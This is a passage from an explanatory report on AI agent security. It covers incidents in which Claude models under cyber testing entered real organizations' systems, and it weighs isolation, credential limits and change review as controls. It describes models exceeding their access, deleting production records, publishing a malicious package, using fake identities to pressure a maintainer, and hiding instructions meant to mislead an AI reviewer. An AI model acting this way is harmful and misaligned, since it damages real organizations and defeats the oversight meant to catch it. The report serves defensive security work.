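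After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration at a testing partner that gave the models internet access, although they had been told in their prompts that they had none. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had tried eight times to exit its task before it turned to a real target.

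| Model | How it got in | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Weaknesses in a company's public systems | Took credentials, opened a production database and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials from a security company's scanner, which had run the model's code | Opened that company's database |
| An internal research model | Basic weaknesses, including credentials on an exposed page | Entered an application, then stopped when it realized the target was real |
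| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A password in a file | Became administrator, took more credentials and viewed one person's data |

Nobody had issued the models credentials for these systems, so the reach calculation needs a wider starting point. Let O be the set of actions an agent can take without any credential, such as opening a public page, registering an account or using a service that asks for no login. With S and R(a) as before, the starting set becomes:

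K₀ = S ∪ ⋃ R(a), for every action a in O

The agent's reach now includes O itself, but the rest of the calculation is unchanged. In the Claude incidents, S contained nothing that opened the real organizations' systems, but actions in O revealed credentials that did. An operator can make S smaller by withholding credentials, but making O smaller mostly requires limiting what the agent can connect to.

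The organizations under attack can also make O smaller by closing open services and replacing weak passwords. Removing leftover credentials would have helped them too, since the models used the password in a file and the scanner's credentials to get further into the organizations' systems. A scanner that runs strangers' code should not have access to credentials for anything important.

Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to block internet access by default, allow a connection only to the model's own API, and keep the API key outside the environment. It also asks them to check these restrictions before every evaluation. It says prompts should give limits as instructions, such as not to use the internet,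 because a statement that there is no internet may be false.

AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access in a test. It is also adding finer network limits and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Its general security monitoring raised an alert only on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded in September that the models had also been reckless and had misread evidence that their targets were real. Better training can make such behavior rarer, but it doesn't yet replace isolation. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi,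 Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in models from other companies.

### Harm through what an agent produces

Mythos 5 reached the security company's scanner by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The model had no access to any of these systems. Their owners' software fetched the code and ran it with whatever access each machine had. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the model had little permission but considerable authority, because other programs acted on what it produced.

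The attempt on the open-source project depended on a person in the same way. Mythos 5 couldn't add code to the project, but the maintainer could, so the model used fake identities to press for approval. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files and messages to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

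Similar harm can occur without an attack. Suppose a coding agent with no access to a company's live systems writes a database update that accidentally deletes old orders. An engineer runs it, and the database accepts it because the engineer's credential permits the change. Bad advice from the agent can do the same damage if the engineer follows it. Withholding more credentials from the agent would not prevent the damage in either case.

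However, limiting the credentials available wherever someone first runs the agent's code would help. A member of the public who distrusted the code from AISI's test opened it in an isolated environment built for suspicious files, and AISI reports no loss. The security company's scanner ran the PyPI package where credentials were available, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's database.

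The other measure is to check a change before it takes effect. Ryan McCurdy of Liquibase, which sells software for managing database changes, told Global Security Mag that a compromised agent and a well-behaved one should face the same controls before their actions reach live systems. This is sensible because the reviewer doesn't have to work out why the agent made the change, and the same controls also cover changes written by people.

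Automated reviewers can be misled too. XenoSpectrum reports that in five of the eight additional runs, Mythos 5 expected an AI to review its code and tried to include instructions for that reviewer. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Automated review therefore works best when combined with tests and a person's decision on the most serious changes, and the reviewing program should not be able to publish anything itself.

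### Which control should come first

Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026) calls identity and authorization the "security control plane" for agents, the part of a system that controls what they may do. Many practitioners also start with these. In *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026), Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv says many organizations have no reliable list of where their agents run, which identities they use and what data they can reach. Without this information, an organization can't sensibly decide which credentials to remove. Experts in the same article note that the tests behind the recent incidents were very different from how most companies use agents.

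Bhushan (2026), who designs identity systems for companies, applies the identity argument to AISI's test in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. He distinguishes failures of containment, as in the Hugging Face attack, from failures of authority. AISI's isolated environment held, but the agents inside it could do more than anyone meant to authorize. Bhushan wants every action to carry proof of who delegated it and for what task, with access narrowing at each step.

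AISI gives more weight to isolation. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. McCurdy considers identity and permissions only part of the answer and wants controls to follow each change through every system it affects.

Each view fits some of the cases much better than others:

| Case | Withholding credentials from the agent | Limiting its connections | Checking changes |
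|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Would probably have prevented it | Little help, because the agent was working on systems at Railway | Would have prevented it |
| EchoLeak | Helps only by separating reading from sending | A stricter list of addresses could have prevented it | No help, because the attack changed nothing |
| AISI's test | No help | Would have prevented the actions | Stopped the malicious code, but not the messages to real people |
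| Claude incidents | No help | Would have prevented them | Little help |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Limited some of the damage | Failed at OpenAI, but helped protect the main database | Kept altered software out of releases |

Bhushan's identity-first proposal works only where something checks an agent's proof of delegation. GitHub lets anyone open an account and had no way of knowing what AISI had authorized. AISI could have sent all the agents' traffic through a gateway that rejected requests without that proof, but the gateway would have worked only if a network limit had blocked every other route to the internet.

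Isolation, by contrast, prevents a great deal of harm when an agent can do its job without outside connections, as in most hacking tests. But an agent that manages a company's cloud systems has to connect to them, and its credentials then largely determine what it can do there. Isolation can also fail. Claude models used connections that somebody had left open, and OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw.

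Controls on changes are the best protection against a deletion or a malicious update, whichever credential the agent has. They don't prevent leaks, because reading and sending data may not change anything a reviewer would see. They also can't cover changes made outside the operator's control, such as to a package on PyPI.

The order in which an operator adds safeguards should therefore depend on the agent's work. An operator testing a model's hacking ability should start with isolation, since the model is supposed to look for ways around other limits. For an agent that works inside a company's systems, it makes more sense to start by limiting credentials, then add checks on irreversible changes. If the agent reads both private data and strangers' messages, limiting where it can send data is just as urgent.

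Since April, Anthropic has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to its most sensitive systems, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. Software also reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. These measures did not cover tests at outside companies, where Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defense.

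### What greater hacking skill changes

An agent that finds a flaw in a server's software may get in without a credential. This skill makes O larger in the reach calculation, because actions that used to require a credential no longer do.

Models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI's results from May 2026, in which a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one simulated network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

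A simple calculation shows how this affects the value of removing credentials. Suppose an agent has to get into three systems in turn to reach a company's customer records, and has the same chance, p, of finding a usable flaw in each. If the first system contains credentials for the other two, one flaw is enough, so the agent succeeds with probability p. If the company has removed those credentials, the agent needs three flaws and succeeds with probability p³:

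| Chance of finding a flaw in each system | Success with leftover credentials | Success without them | How many times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 4 |
| 90% | 90% | 72.9% | 1.2 |

Removing credentials always helps in this example, but it helps much less against a very skilled agent. The calculation also assumes that the three chances are independent. If all three systems run the same software, the same flaw may give the agent access to all of them, and removing the credentials then barely helps.

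Network isolation, credential brokers and token issuers are software, and may have flaws that a more capable agent could exploit. This qualifies the earlier argument that withholding credentials works equally well against more capable agents.

Withholding credentials still slows a skilled agent and probably makes its work easier to detect. Looking for a new flaw at every step usually takes more attempts than using a valid key, and requests with a valid key look much like normal traffic. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but gave it to selected companies so they could find and fix software weaknesses. If these fixes cut the chance of a usable flaw from 50% to 10% per system, removing the leftover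 credentials in the example would make a break-in 100 times less likely, instead of four times less likely.
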